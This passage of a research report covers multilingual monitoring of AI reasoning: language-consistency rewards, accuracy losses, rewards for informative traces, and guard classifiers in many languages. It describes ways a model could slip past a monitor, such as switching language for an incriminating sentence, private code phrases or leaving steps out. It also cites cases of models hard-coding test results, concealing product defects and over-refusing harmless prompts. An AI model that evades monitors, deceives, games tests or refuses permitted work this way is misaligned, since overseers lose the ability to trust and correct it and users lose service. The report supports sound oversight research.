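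When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a common language detector labelled 44% of the mixtures as English. The English threshold was lower than the Hindi one because the median English score was lower. Applying it to the mixtures raised acceptance from the intended 50% to 75%.

### Right answers that a matcher rejects

Zhao and colleagues avoided judge models by using questions with fixed answers, which a program can check. But language also causes problems for programs that compare answers, because people write the same number in different ways.

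A simple matcher finds the last number in the output, removes commas and compares the result with the stored answer. It can go wrong at each step:

| What the model writes | What it means | What the matcher does |
|---|---|---|
| १३५३५ | 13535 in Hindi digits | Finds no number if it looks only for the characters 0 to 9 |
| 1万3535 | 13535, with the Chinese character for ten thousand | Reads 3535 |
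| 1.234 | 1,234 in German | Reads a number slightly above 1 |
| 3,5 | 3.5 in German | Removes the comma and reads 35 |

In the last case, the matcher rejects a right answer if the stored answer is 3.5 and accepts a wrong one if the stored answer is 35. Converting all digits to one form fixes the first row. The German rows are harder to fix because "1.234" is a different number in English, so the program has to identify which convention the model used.

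During training, these errors can look like a difference in ability. The reward depends on how often a right answer also passes the matcher:

rewarded share = share that is right × share of right answers that the matcher accepts

Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right in Bengali and 50% in English, but writes a quarter of its correct Bengali answers in Bengali digits, which the matcher rejects. It earns a reward on 60% × 75% = 45% of the Bengali problems and on 50% of the English ones. Training then favours English, even though the model reasons better in Bengali. The model could instead learn to use the digits 0 to 9 and keep reasoning in Bengali, which would be harmless. If a model drifts into English during training, reading a sample of the rejected answers can help rule out this kind of matching error before concluding that the model reasons better in English.

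A judge model can recognise a right answer in an unexpected format, but using one reintroduces the inconsistency described above. Doğruöz and colleagues note that researchers have shown that judges work better than exact matching only in English. They recommend keeping conventional measures alongside the judge, partly to catch text in the wrong language.

### The same misbehaviour in every language

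None of these studies translates traces of real misbehaviour and compares a monitor's detection rates across languages at equal false-alarm rates. A study that did this could use traces from coding tasks in which the model's actions prove that it cheated, so nobody has to infer cheating from the text. Professional translators would translate these traces, and harmless ones from the same tasks, into languages such as Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, leaving code and file names unchanged, as a model usually would. Testers would also run the monitor on the code and file names alone, because a monitor that reacts to a function called "skip_tests" may do well on Swahili traces even if it can't interpret Swahili.

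Using the same traces in every language makes the comparison between languages more precise. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of 400 misbehaving traces in English and 69% in Hindi, with 10% caught only in English and 4% only in Hindi. The standard error of the six-point difference is 1.8 points. With 400 different traces in each language, it would be 3.2 points, and testers would need about three times as many traces to reach the same precision.

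Most of the work would go into harmless traces. With 1,000 of them and a threshold that flags ten, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If each trace is 1,000 words long, testers would also have to translate a million words per language. They could save money by choosing short traces, or by accepting a false-alarm rate of 5%, which they can estimate from fewer examples.

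Two more versions of each misbehaving trace would be worth testing. In one, only the incriminating sentence changes language, because a model under pressure would have the most reason to switch there. In the other, the model itself writes the trace in the second language, such as Hindi, while cheating on the same task. If the monitor does well on the translations but badly on the traces the model wrote in Hindi, it can read Hindi, and the problem lies in how the model writes it.

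## Holding a model's reasoning to one language

If a monitor reads English well and Hindi badly, a developer can improve the monitor or train the model to reason in English. Training the model is often easier, and several developers already do something similar. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that the developers of the reasoning models Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, like DeepSeek, used a language consistency reward to suppress language mixing.

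### DeepSeek's reward

After R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek built R1 in stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* says the company added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward, for general tasks as well as reasoning problems. The company kept the language reward in a second round of reinforcement learning. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train open models, says that between the two rounds DeepSeek also discarded mixed-language traces from the examples it used for further fine-tuning. R1's language use therefore comes from selected examples as well as from the reward.

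To isolate the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned from the same kind of starting examples as R1. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, plots about 5,000 training steps. The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward had comparable maths scores and slightly lower coding scores.

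This is good evidence that the reward prevents drift, but weaker evidence of how much it hurts performance. The graph's axis for language consistency starts at 86%, so even the model without the reward seems to have kept most of its words in the target language, leaving little mixing for the reward to remove. DeepSeek also didn't test whether a monitor caught more misbehaviour in the more consistent traces.

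### How much mixing the reward allows

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the language reward has full weight. A 1,000-word trace with 40 foreign words gets a language reward of 0.96 instead of 1, so it loses 0.04. Mixing still increases the average reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than four percentage points. More generally, mixing pays when

gain in success rate > weight of the language reward × share of foreign words

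In practice the share is often much smaller than 4%. Li and colleagues found that only 0.38% of R1's tokens were outside Chinese when it solved Chinese maths problems. If the share of words is similar, this mixing lowers the reward by about 0.004, which an improvement of half a percentage point in accuracy would more than offset. So it is not very surprising that R1 still switched languages in 27% of those problems.

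The penalty for each foreign word also shrinks as the trace gets longer. Forty foreign words incur a penalty of 0.04 in a trace of 1,000 words but 0.004 in one of 10,000. A model could therefore reduce the penalty by padding its reasoning with English.

The four-point threshold applies to answers to a single question. Across a whole training set, the balance depends on how GRPO scales rewards. The algorithm divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers, so a small difference in language matters a lot when nothing else varies. Take 16 answers, half of them with 40 foreign words in 1,000:

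| Right answers in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage lost by mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 10 of 16 | about 0.48 | about 0.08 |

The language reward has most of its effect on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If the training set contains many of these, the model may stop mixing languages even though mixing helps by more than four points on the remaining questions. Two developers could use the same reward formula and get quite different amounts of mixing because one chose easier problems.

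### A high score can hide the important sentence

The share of words in the target language is a poor measure of how much a reader can understand. For example, a 1,000-word trace from a coding task might be in English apart from 40 Chinese technical terms, and score 0.96. Another trace of the same length might be in English apart from one 15-word Chinese sentence containing the model's plan to hard-code the results that the tests expect, and score 0.985. A reader who knows only English would follow nearly all of the first trace but miss the cheating in the second, even though the second scores higher.

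A stricter rule can withhold all reward unless the output is in the target language. In *R3S* (2026), a right answer earns a reward of 1 only if a language detector assigns both the trace and the answer to the target language and the output passes checks on format and repetition. A wrong answer that passes the same checks earns 0.1. Anything else earns 0, so a right answer cannot make up for a trace that the detector rejects.

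But a detector that gives one label to a whole text may well classify the trace containing the 15-word Chinese sentence as English. If it does, the stricter rule reduces the penalty for the sentence from 0.015 to zero. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* found this weakness in M-Thinker, the training method behind the superficial target-language reasoning mentioned earlier. A second reward, from a judge model, favoured the models' stronger reasoning in English and Chinese.

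Checking each sentence separately would help, because a ratio for the whole trace can miss a short foreign passage. For this reason, Kirouane and Petrocheilos labelled the language of every sentence in about 150 traces per condition in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen model switched languages 16.4 times per 100 sentences on Greek questions before training, and they found no switches after it was fine-tuned on Greek reasoning. A training reward could also check each sentence, for example by withholding the language reward if any full sentence is in another language, while allowing names, quotations and formulas.

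### The price of reasoning in the user's language

English is usually convenient for a developer's monitor, but a user who wants to check the reasoning needs it in a language they read. *When Models Reason in Your Language*, by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), tested two families of reasoning models and found that even the most advanced often reverted to English or wrote fragmented reasoning in other languages. Prompts that pushed them to reason in the user's language made the reasoning easier to oversee but lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on just 100 examples reduced the language mismatch but still lowered accuracy.

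Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, measured the loss in nine languages, keeping the question in each language and varying only the language of the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B-Base after fine-tuning on 20,000 English traces. MATH-500 is the set of maths problems used earlier, and AIME combines problems from two years of a harder competition.

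| Language of the question | MATH-500, English reasoning | MATH-500, same language as question | AIME, English reasoning | AIME, same language as question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4 | 89.2 | 45.7 | 31.0 |
| Chinese | 96.0 | 70.6 | 43.0 | 24.3 |
| Thai | 91.6 | 77.4 | 44.0 | 22.3 |
| Latvian | 93.6 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 12.7 |
| Telugu | 90.2 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 3.0 |
| Swahili | 71.4 | 21.2 | 24.7 | 0.3 |
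| Average of all nine | 90.4 | 62.0 | 40.1 | 15.9 |

Holding the model's reasoning to one language lowers its accuracy by anywhere from five points in French to 60 in Telugu on the same test. The loss is larger on harder tests. Reasoning in French loses about a twentieth of the right answers on MATH-500 but about a third on AIME. Another table in the paper gives 75.8 for Chinese on MATH-500, apparently for the same model, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

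Using larger models didn't solve the problem. Barua and colleagues tested models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 and found that reasoning in the question's language cut accuracy by an average of 28.8% at 32 billion parameters. In all nine languages, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model working entirely in English.

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from trouble writing at length in the question's language. In a 70-billion-parameter model, failures to produce a proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the question's language. The share of errors caused by faulty reasoning steps fell from 47.6% to 34.4%, but the model made more errors overall, so its reasoning may not have improved.

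These models had also had little practice reasoning in the required language. When Barua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,000 reasoning traces translated into Telugu, its AIME score in Telugu rose from 3.3% to 15.3%, although it saw only a twentieth as many examples as the English-trained version. In French, where the English-trained version already did fairly well, the same approach lowered the score by two points. Training on translated traces thus seems most useful where restricting the language lowers accuracy most, though 15.3% is less than half of what the English-trained version achieved on Telugu questions by reasoning in English.

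### Cross-lingual collapse and its remedies

The price also affects what a model learns during reinforcement learning. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* calls the drift into English described earlier cross-lingual collapse. The researchers tried several ways to keep Llama-3.2-3B reasoning in Ukrainian. Here are results for two of them:

| Training | Arithmetic accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH500 accuracy | Ukrainian words |
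|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Right answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| Right answers, less random sampling | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, problems in four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% | 77.5% |

On school arithmetic, the model with less random sampling kept 11.8 of the 17.1 points that unrestricted training added. On the harder MATH500 problems, it kept only 1.8 of 12.0. Training on problems in four languages left MATH500 accuracy below its starting level. A remedy can therefore preserve most of the benefit of training on easy problems but remove nearly all of it on harder ones.

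The researchers also tried a language consistency reward like DeepSeek's, which they judged better than changing the sampling. The reward almost completely prevented the collapse but reduced the accuracy gain. They call this reduction "modest" in one place, but elsewhere say that their remedies removed much of the gain.

In a separate Korean experiment, the reward lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions only slightly, from 31.5% to 31.0%. This is weak evidence that the reward does little harm, because the model wrote 72% of its words in Korean even without it, so there was little drift to prevent. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since guessing on four-option questions would score 25%.

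### Greek reasoning with almost no measurable loss

Kirouane and Petrocheilos got a much more encouraging result by first fine-tuning models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on 118,092 mostly Greek examples, about half of which contained reasoning. They tested the models on 1,000 Greek questions. Before fine-tuning, none of the reasoning traces was in Greek, and most mixed English and Greek. After fine-tuning, about 98% were in Greek.

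On accuracy, the researchers report that almost nothing happened. However, all four fine-tuned models they released scored below their own starting models in maths, commonsense and logic. The Qwen results show why they discount these losses:

| Qwen | Maths | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all answers | 92.9 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| Greek reasoning, all answers | 83.3 | 75.8 | 37.3 |
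| Original, answers in the requested format | 96.0 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| Greek reasoning, answers in the requested format | 95.8 | 78.8 | 39.5 |

The fine-tuned model often did not end its responses with the answer line that the scoring program required. Among responses that included it, the drop in the maths score nearly disappears, but a drop of a few points remains in the other two subjects. This comparison is also imperfect, since a model may follow the format more often on easier questions.

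A more direct test varied only the language of the fine-tuned model's reasoning, keeping the questions and the language of the answer the same. The difference was 1.4 points, well within the noise. An earlier comparison had shown Greek 17.5 points behind English, but its English questions were easier.

Random variation between training runs makes small differences hard to interpret in every comparison of this kind. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the scores ranged from 68.7 to 76.4. A slight drop like the one DeepSeek saw in coding could therefore be chance, but a real loss of three or four points could also go unnoticed.

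Training probably explains much of the difference from the results in Telugu and Swahili. The Greek models had 59,107 reasoning examples, whereas the model in the table of nine languages had learned to reason only from English ones. The Greek tasks were also easier, including school arithmetic and short commonsense questions but not AIME, and reasoning in a language other than English hurts performance most on long, hard problems. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* cites another case where fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning succeeded. A model's reasoning was moved into German, French, Italian or Spanish with little loss in performance, but all four languages have plenty of training text.

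About 98% of the Greek models' traces also stayed in Greek through later training that rewarded only right answers. Unlike Llama, which already used some English before the training that led to the collapse in Ukrainian, these models almost never used English on Greek questions, so there was little English to reinforce. A developer might therefore be able to establish the language through examples and skip the language reward, at least for a short training run on problems that aren't too hard.

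### Cheaper ways to choose the language

Setting the reasoning language when the model runs can reduce accuracy less than rewarding it in training. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), researchers added a language reward to a method that otherwise lets the model explore several languages. Consistency improved in most languages, but accuracy fell, especially in low-resource ones. When they instead trained without the reward and began each reasoning trace with a short prefix in the question's language, the model reasoned entirely in that language for ten languages, but not for Swahili. Accuracy remained above that of ordinary GRPO. The problems were school arithmetic, so the prefix might reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

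Prompting a model to reason in one language can reduce its accuracy. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting raised one small model's language consistency on a multilingual maths test from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered its accuracy by 11.3%. The paper's own method gives the model hints in different languages during training and rewards it for staying in the right language. On a score that combines accuracy and consistency, this method improved on GRPO with a language reward by an average of 24.1% on the same test.

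*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can reach the right answer in the wrong language, or keep to the right language and get the answer wrong. A score that combines correctness and language consistency is therefore useful, but it doesn't show how many right answers a developer gave up to make the reasoning readable, so the two should also be reported separately.

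If the aim is only to help an English-reading monitor, holding the model to English sacrifices the least accuracy. On MATH-500, the Qwen model in the table of nine languages kept 95.6% of its English accuracy when the questions were in other languages and the reasoning was in English. The loss is larger where the original wording matters, as in the Korean culture tests described earlier, though a rule that permits quotations and names would avoid some of it. Holding a model to Chinese can reduce accuracy more, as with the 5.6-point loss when Li and colleagues blocked English words.

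### Does a language reward put pressure on the reasoning?

Rewarding readable reasoning means training on how the reasoning looks, which many safety researchers want developers to avoid. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* lists incentives for readability as a common practice among open-model developers, and raises the question of whether preventing language drift leads to obfuscation. A model trained to write readable English might do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

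A language rule doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning. "I'll hard-code the expected results" and "I'll fix the function" are both in English, so both get a language reward of 1. A penalty from a misbehaviour monitor, by contrast, would make the first sentence less likely. The language reward therefore gives a cheating model no incentive to disguise its plan within English, and it reduces the reward for hiding the plan in Chinese.

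This reply is mostly right, but a model can also avoid the penalty by omitting foreign-language text instead of translating it. If one sentence in Chinese lowers the reward by 0.015, the model can recover the full amount by writing the sentence in English or by leaving it out. Omission lowers accuracy if the solution needs the written step, so training should then favour translation, but if the model can do the step internally, it gets no extra reward for writing it. The risk of omission is therefore greatest in capable models, which can do more without writing, and for foreign-language asides that aren't necessary calculations.

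R1's traces can't show whether this happens, because DeepSeek also trained R1 to be harmless with a separate reward model that read the reasoning as well as the final response. That reward put direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, so any admissions missing from the traces might have nothing to do with the language reward. Avoiding rewards on the reasoning doesn't remove all pressure on it either, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning.

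Some evidence suggests that limited pressure on a model's reasoning does little damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still expects that enough pressure would cause harm, and it aims to avoid grading reasoning. A language reward is probably safer than the kind of grading OpenAI worries about, but it often applies throughout training, so the lack of clear harm from a few accidents is only weak evidence that it is safe.

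Researchers could directly test the effect of a language reward by training copies of a model with and without it on coding tasks where cheating is provable. They would translate all the traces into English before giving them to a monitor, so that differences in language couldn't affect the result. If the monitor caught less cheating by the copies trained with the reward, at the same false-alarm rate, the reward would have removed useful content along with the foreign words.

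### Rewarding traces that predict the output

A trace can be entirely in English and still leave out information a monitor needs, and a language reward wouldn't restore it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

Anwar and colleagues address this by rewarding a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. They sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt, then ask how much more probable each output is after its own trace than after the average trace in the group:

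reward = log(probability after its own trace / average probability after all traces in the group) / output length

Suppose a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the output has probability 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero, because reading the trace doesn't help predict the output. The method caps the reward for the more informative traces in each group, so training concentrates on the least informative ones.

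A model could raise this reward by inventing a code. It might write "the weather is nice" before every program that hard-codes its test results, and the phrase would then predict the cheating perfectly without helping a monitor. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise a model for following a given trace with different outputs than the original model would. The original model doesn't hard-code results after writing "the weather is nice", so giving the phrase that meaning incurs a penalty. They don't claim that this guarantees readable reasoning.

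The method has worked well on models whose reasoning had become misleading. One was a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects, and had then read about a monitor and the threat of being shut down. Training with the method cut the share of replies in which the model denied a defect from 55.6% to 24.5%. A monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. When training rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught 38.8%, so length doesn't explain the improvement. In the coding experiment described earlier, the model cheated in 26.6% of solutions, down from 86.3%, mostly because it moved towards reasoning that already led to correct code.

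### Informative in which language?

The reward for informative reasoning doesn't by itself keep a trace in English. An English trace and its Chinese translation get the same reward if the model is equally likely to produce the output after either one. Equal likelihood is realistic for a bilingual model, since English and Chinese traces worked about equally well when Zhao and colleagues swapped them.

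The penalty against private codes doesn't prevent the switch either. It applies to changes in what sentences mean, so the model can still change which traces it writes. A model that already understands Chinese can therefore switch to it from English without changing what any sentence means. The penalty also uses the starting model's meanings as its standard, so if that model already uses "scoreboard" to mean a grader, the penalty helps preserve that odd meaning.

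The objective probably discourages languages that the model reads badly, because a trace it can't use will do little to predict its output. But it may not discourage languages that the model reads well and the monitor doesn't. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between missing information, poor legibility and monitor errors, and say that their method targets missing information.

*Learning to Be Monitored* uses a judge model in the reward. The judge predicts from the reasoning whether a specified outcome, such as a deliberately wrong answer, will occur, and a separate check of the final answer decides whether the prediction was right. The model gains 4 for a correct warning, loses 2 for a false alarm or a missed case, and gets 0 when the judge correctly predicts that the outcome won't occur. If the judge reads English better than Chinese, this should push the reasoning towards English. But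 a deliberately wrong answer that the model announces in its reasoning earns 4, while an honest right answer earns 0, so training could encourage the bad behaviour as well as its disclosure. The researchers also acknowledge that the reward doesn't guarantee general accuracy.

A model trained with a judge can also learn to exploit that particular judge. Anwar and colleagues avoid this by using no monitor feedback. Their method builds on *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, in which adding the reward for informative traces kept cheating much lower than training against a monitor alone. This held when the researchers replaced the Qwen monitor with a Llama one.

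Combining that reward with a language reward is therefore attractive. The language reward would favor an English sentence over its Chinese equivalent, and the reward for informative traces would discourage the model from leaving the sentence out if it helps to predict the output. Anwar and colleagues didn't test this combination. A code made of ordinary English words could still satisfy both rewards, so the penalty on changed meanings would remain necessary.

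## Monitors and graders that read many languages

A developer can extend the monitor to more languages instead of restricting the model to one. This avoids the loss of accuracy that a language rule causes. It also helps the monitor read users' messages, which can be in any language even if the model is restricted. The developer can translate everything into English before an English check, or train a single classifier that reads many languages. Researchers have mostly tested both designs on harmful prompts and toxic comments, so the results are indirect evidence about monitors that look for cheating in long reasoning traces.

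### Translating before checking

In the translation design, a program identifies the language of the text. If it isn't English, a translation model writes an English version, and an English monitor scores that version. The developer has to build only one monitor, and every improvement to it helps in all languages. But the monitor receives only the translation, so it can't catch anything the translation leaves out.

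*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared translating comments before classifying them with classifying the original text. It used comments in 17 languages that people had labelled toxic or harmless, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Translating first scored higher than ready-made classifiers applied to the original text in 13 of 16 languages. It scored higher in only three of seven languages when the classifiers had been trained on comments from the same source as the test.

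These comparisons use the best combination of parts for each design, chosen on the test itself, and translation had more combinations to choose from. But translation's advantage doesn't depend on this, because it still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both designs used the same multilingual classifier. It helped most in languages that translators handle well, which are mostly those with plenty of text online.

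The study also prompted a small general model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the comments. In six of the seven lower-resource languages, it judged English translations more accurately than the originals. So a model can translate a language well enough to be useful and still judge text in that language badly.

A translator may also refuse to translate. Llama 3.1 sometimes declined to translate toxic comments, and a polite refusal looks harmless to an English monitor. These failures affect the text that most needs monitoring. Fine-tuning the model on translation stopped the refusals in every case that people checked, but made toxicity detection worse in some low-resource languages.

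*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same problem in training data that Astroware AI translated for its guard classifier. A refusal in Swahili got past a filter that looked for English refusal phrases, and entered the data with a harmless label. The company now measures how similar each translation is in meaning to 16 stock refusals. Real refusals score 0.85 to 0.95 and ordinary translations 0.40 to 0.61, so the company discards anything above 0.72. A monitor could use the same filter, but should send any passage the translator refused to another translator or a person instead of discarding it.

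### One classifier for ten languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao, Burmese and Chinese. They started with SeaLLM, a chat model that already reads these languages, and fine-tuned it on 14,800 labelled prompts. They put each prompt in a template with a list of kinds of unsafe content and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

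The fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices to them:

new weights = original weights + A × B

A square weight matrix in this model has 3,584 rows and columns, or about 12.8 million numbers. With the narrow side set to 8, A and B together have about 57,000, so training a guard takes little compute if a suitable multilingual model already exists.

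To see how existing guards cope, Shan and colleagues translated a set of unsafe English prompts with Google Translate. The guards detected these shares:

| Guard | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% |

The smaller Llama Guard seems to perform about the same in every language, but only because its flagging was no better than random. On the full test, 36% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, the same percentage as among all the prompts.

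In a test of 97,011 unsafe and 169,433 safe prompts, SEALGuard detected 97.2% of the unsafe prompts, and 98.9% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. It therefore wrongly flagged roughly 1,050 of the safe prompts, or 0.6%.

These results probably overstate how well SEALGuard works. The safe prompts all came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while the unsafe ones came from collections of harmful questions. Training and test prompts came from the same collections, so the classifier could score well by learning to recognize Alpaca instructions. A harder test would include safe prompts on the same subjects as the unsafe ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The existing guards also had no training on these collections, which partly explains the gap between them and SEALGuard.

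### Thirteen languages standing in for a hundred

Training data in every language would be expensive, so Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 and ran them through XLM-R, a multilingual model that turns text into vectors. They then averaged the vectors for each language and used a clustering algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups, one of which included Hindi, Marathi, Sinhala and Sindhi.

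They picked one or two data-rich languages from each group, translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them, and fine-tuned XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe. They call all 13 languages high-resource, but Deng and colleagues class one of them, Swahili, as low-resource.

Training in one language does carry over to its neighbours. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi itself. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with the detection rate:

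F1 = 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection)

The choice of group seems to matter less than you would expect from the method. A classifier trained on Chinese scored less than a point higher on East and Southeast Asian languages than one trained on Hindi.

The larger version of CREST had average F1 scores of 82.6 to 86.3 in 11 languages it had not trained on, compared with 86.3 in English. However, four of the six test sets behind these averages contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on them. Because false alarms are impossible on these sets, precision is always 1 and the detection rate is F1/(2 − F1). The table gives this rate for two of the sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, next to the F1 score on JailbreakBench, where half the prompts are harmless.

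| Language | Detected, HarmBench | Detected, StrongREJECT | F1, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 93% | 78.1 |
| Galician | 80% | 95% | 77.9 |
| Javanese | 82% | 96% | 74.9 |
| Icelandic | 77% | 86% | 74.4 |
| Sinhala | 73% | 89% | 72.7 |
| Hausa | 80% | 84% | 71.5 |
| Thai | 77% | 92% | 68.6 |

CREST's detection of harmful prompts remains good outside English. But on JailbreakBench, which also includes harmless prompts, its Thai score is barely above the 66.7 it would get by flagging everything. Bansal and Mishra don't report false-alarm rates, but the scores allow a rough estimate. If CREST caught 80% of the harmful prompts in both English and Thai, it must have flagged about 25% of the harmless ones in English and 53% in Thai.

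### False alarms in Hindi and Thai

HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this. An earlier version had flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, apparently because it had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. The developers therefore paired each type of harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, using similar words, and translated both into 46 languages. A classifier trained on these pairs should learn that neither the topic nor the script makes a prompt harmful.

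*HaloGuard 1.0* reports both kinds of error, which few of these papers do. These are the figures for its two sizes, 0.8 and 4 billion parameters:

| Languages | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew group | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
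| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The developers compare these false-alarm rates with 4.3% for English, but that figure comes from other tests. On the same test, the English rate is 22.1%, so the smaller guard performs about as well in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic as in English. The Indic and Southeast Asian rows probably cover only Hindi and Thai, respectively, because the overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set that includes no other languages from those groups. HaloGuard was also trained on seven African languages, such as isiZulu and Yoruba, but that test set includes none of them.

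The developers' own figures don't support their explanation that the false alarms come from a shortage of harmful training examples. Such examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, against 45.4% of the English data. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for Arabic-script languages (27.7%), where the guard does much better.

F1 makes the problem look milder than it is. The error rates imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 60. The smaller HaloGuard scores 87.1 in English but only 66.2 in Hindi and 66.6 in Thai. *CultureGuard* (2025) gives F1 scores for three other guards on PolyGuardPrompts:

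| Guard | English | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 76.2 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 73.8 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 82.7 | 58.8 | 41.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

The guard that scores best in English here scores worst in all four other languages, and the newer Llama Guard scores worse than the older one in every language. English scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a multilingual guard.

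*BabelSafe* (2026) describes another guard, BabelGuard, whose larger version lets developers supply their own safety rules. *Opir* (2026) presents small, fast guard models trained on translations in 23 languages. As with SEALGuard, CREST and HaloGuard, their developers ran the published tests themselves. Someone else should test these guards at equal false-alarm rates before a developer relies on them.

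False alarms do the most harm to people who have few alternatives. If the guard blocks what it flags, a Hindi speaker loses access to a service that works normally in English. The test includes adversarial prompts, so everyday messages would probably trigger fewer alarms, but the difference between languages may well remain. The model behind the guard may also refuse harmless prompts. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, in English and six African languages. If alarms go to human reviewers instead, the developer needs reviewers who read Thai, and more of them per message than for English.

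A guard's error rates can also shift even if the guard stays the same. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples and had a guard label its answers to attack prompts. The share flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but by only 0.9 percentage points in English. Some of the Korean rise may be false alarms, since the flagged share of answers to harmless Korean prompts also rose by 5.5 points. In Swahili, the model's refusal rate on attack prompts fell by 9.3 points, yet the flagged share rose by only 0.3 points. Either the new answers were harmless or the guard missed the harm, and no person has checked that guard in Swahili. Thresholds set for each language therefore need rechecking whenever the monitored model changes.

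### What translation costs

Providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and translation involves a lot of writing. Let r be the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token, and k the length of the English translation divided by the length of the original, both in tokens. If reading a trace directly costs 1, translating it costs 1 to read the original and r × k to write the English, and the monitor then spends k reading the result:

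cost of translating and checking = 1 + k × (r + 1)

With r = 5 and k = 1, this comes to 7. If only a share f of traces needs translation, the average is

average cost = 1 + f × k × (r + 1)

so translating 5% of traces raises the average cost by 30%. Price ratios vary between models. If r were 8, a translated trace would cost ten times as much as one the monitor reads directly, and the average would rise by 45%.

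The translator can cost less than the monitor, however. At a tenth of the monitor's price per token, it would cut the cost of a translated trace from 7 to 1.6, and the average increase to 3%. A developer could then afford to translate everything that isn't English, provided a cheap translator is good enough.

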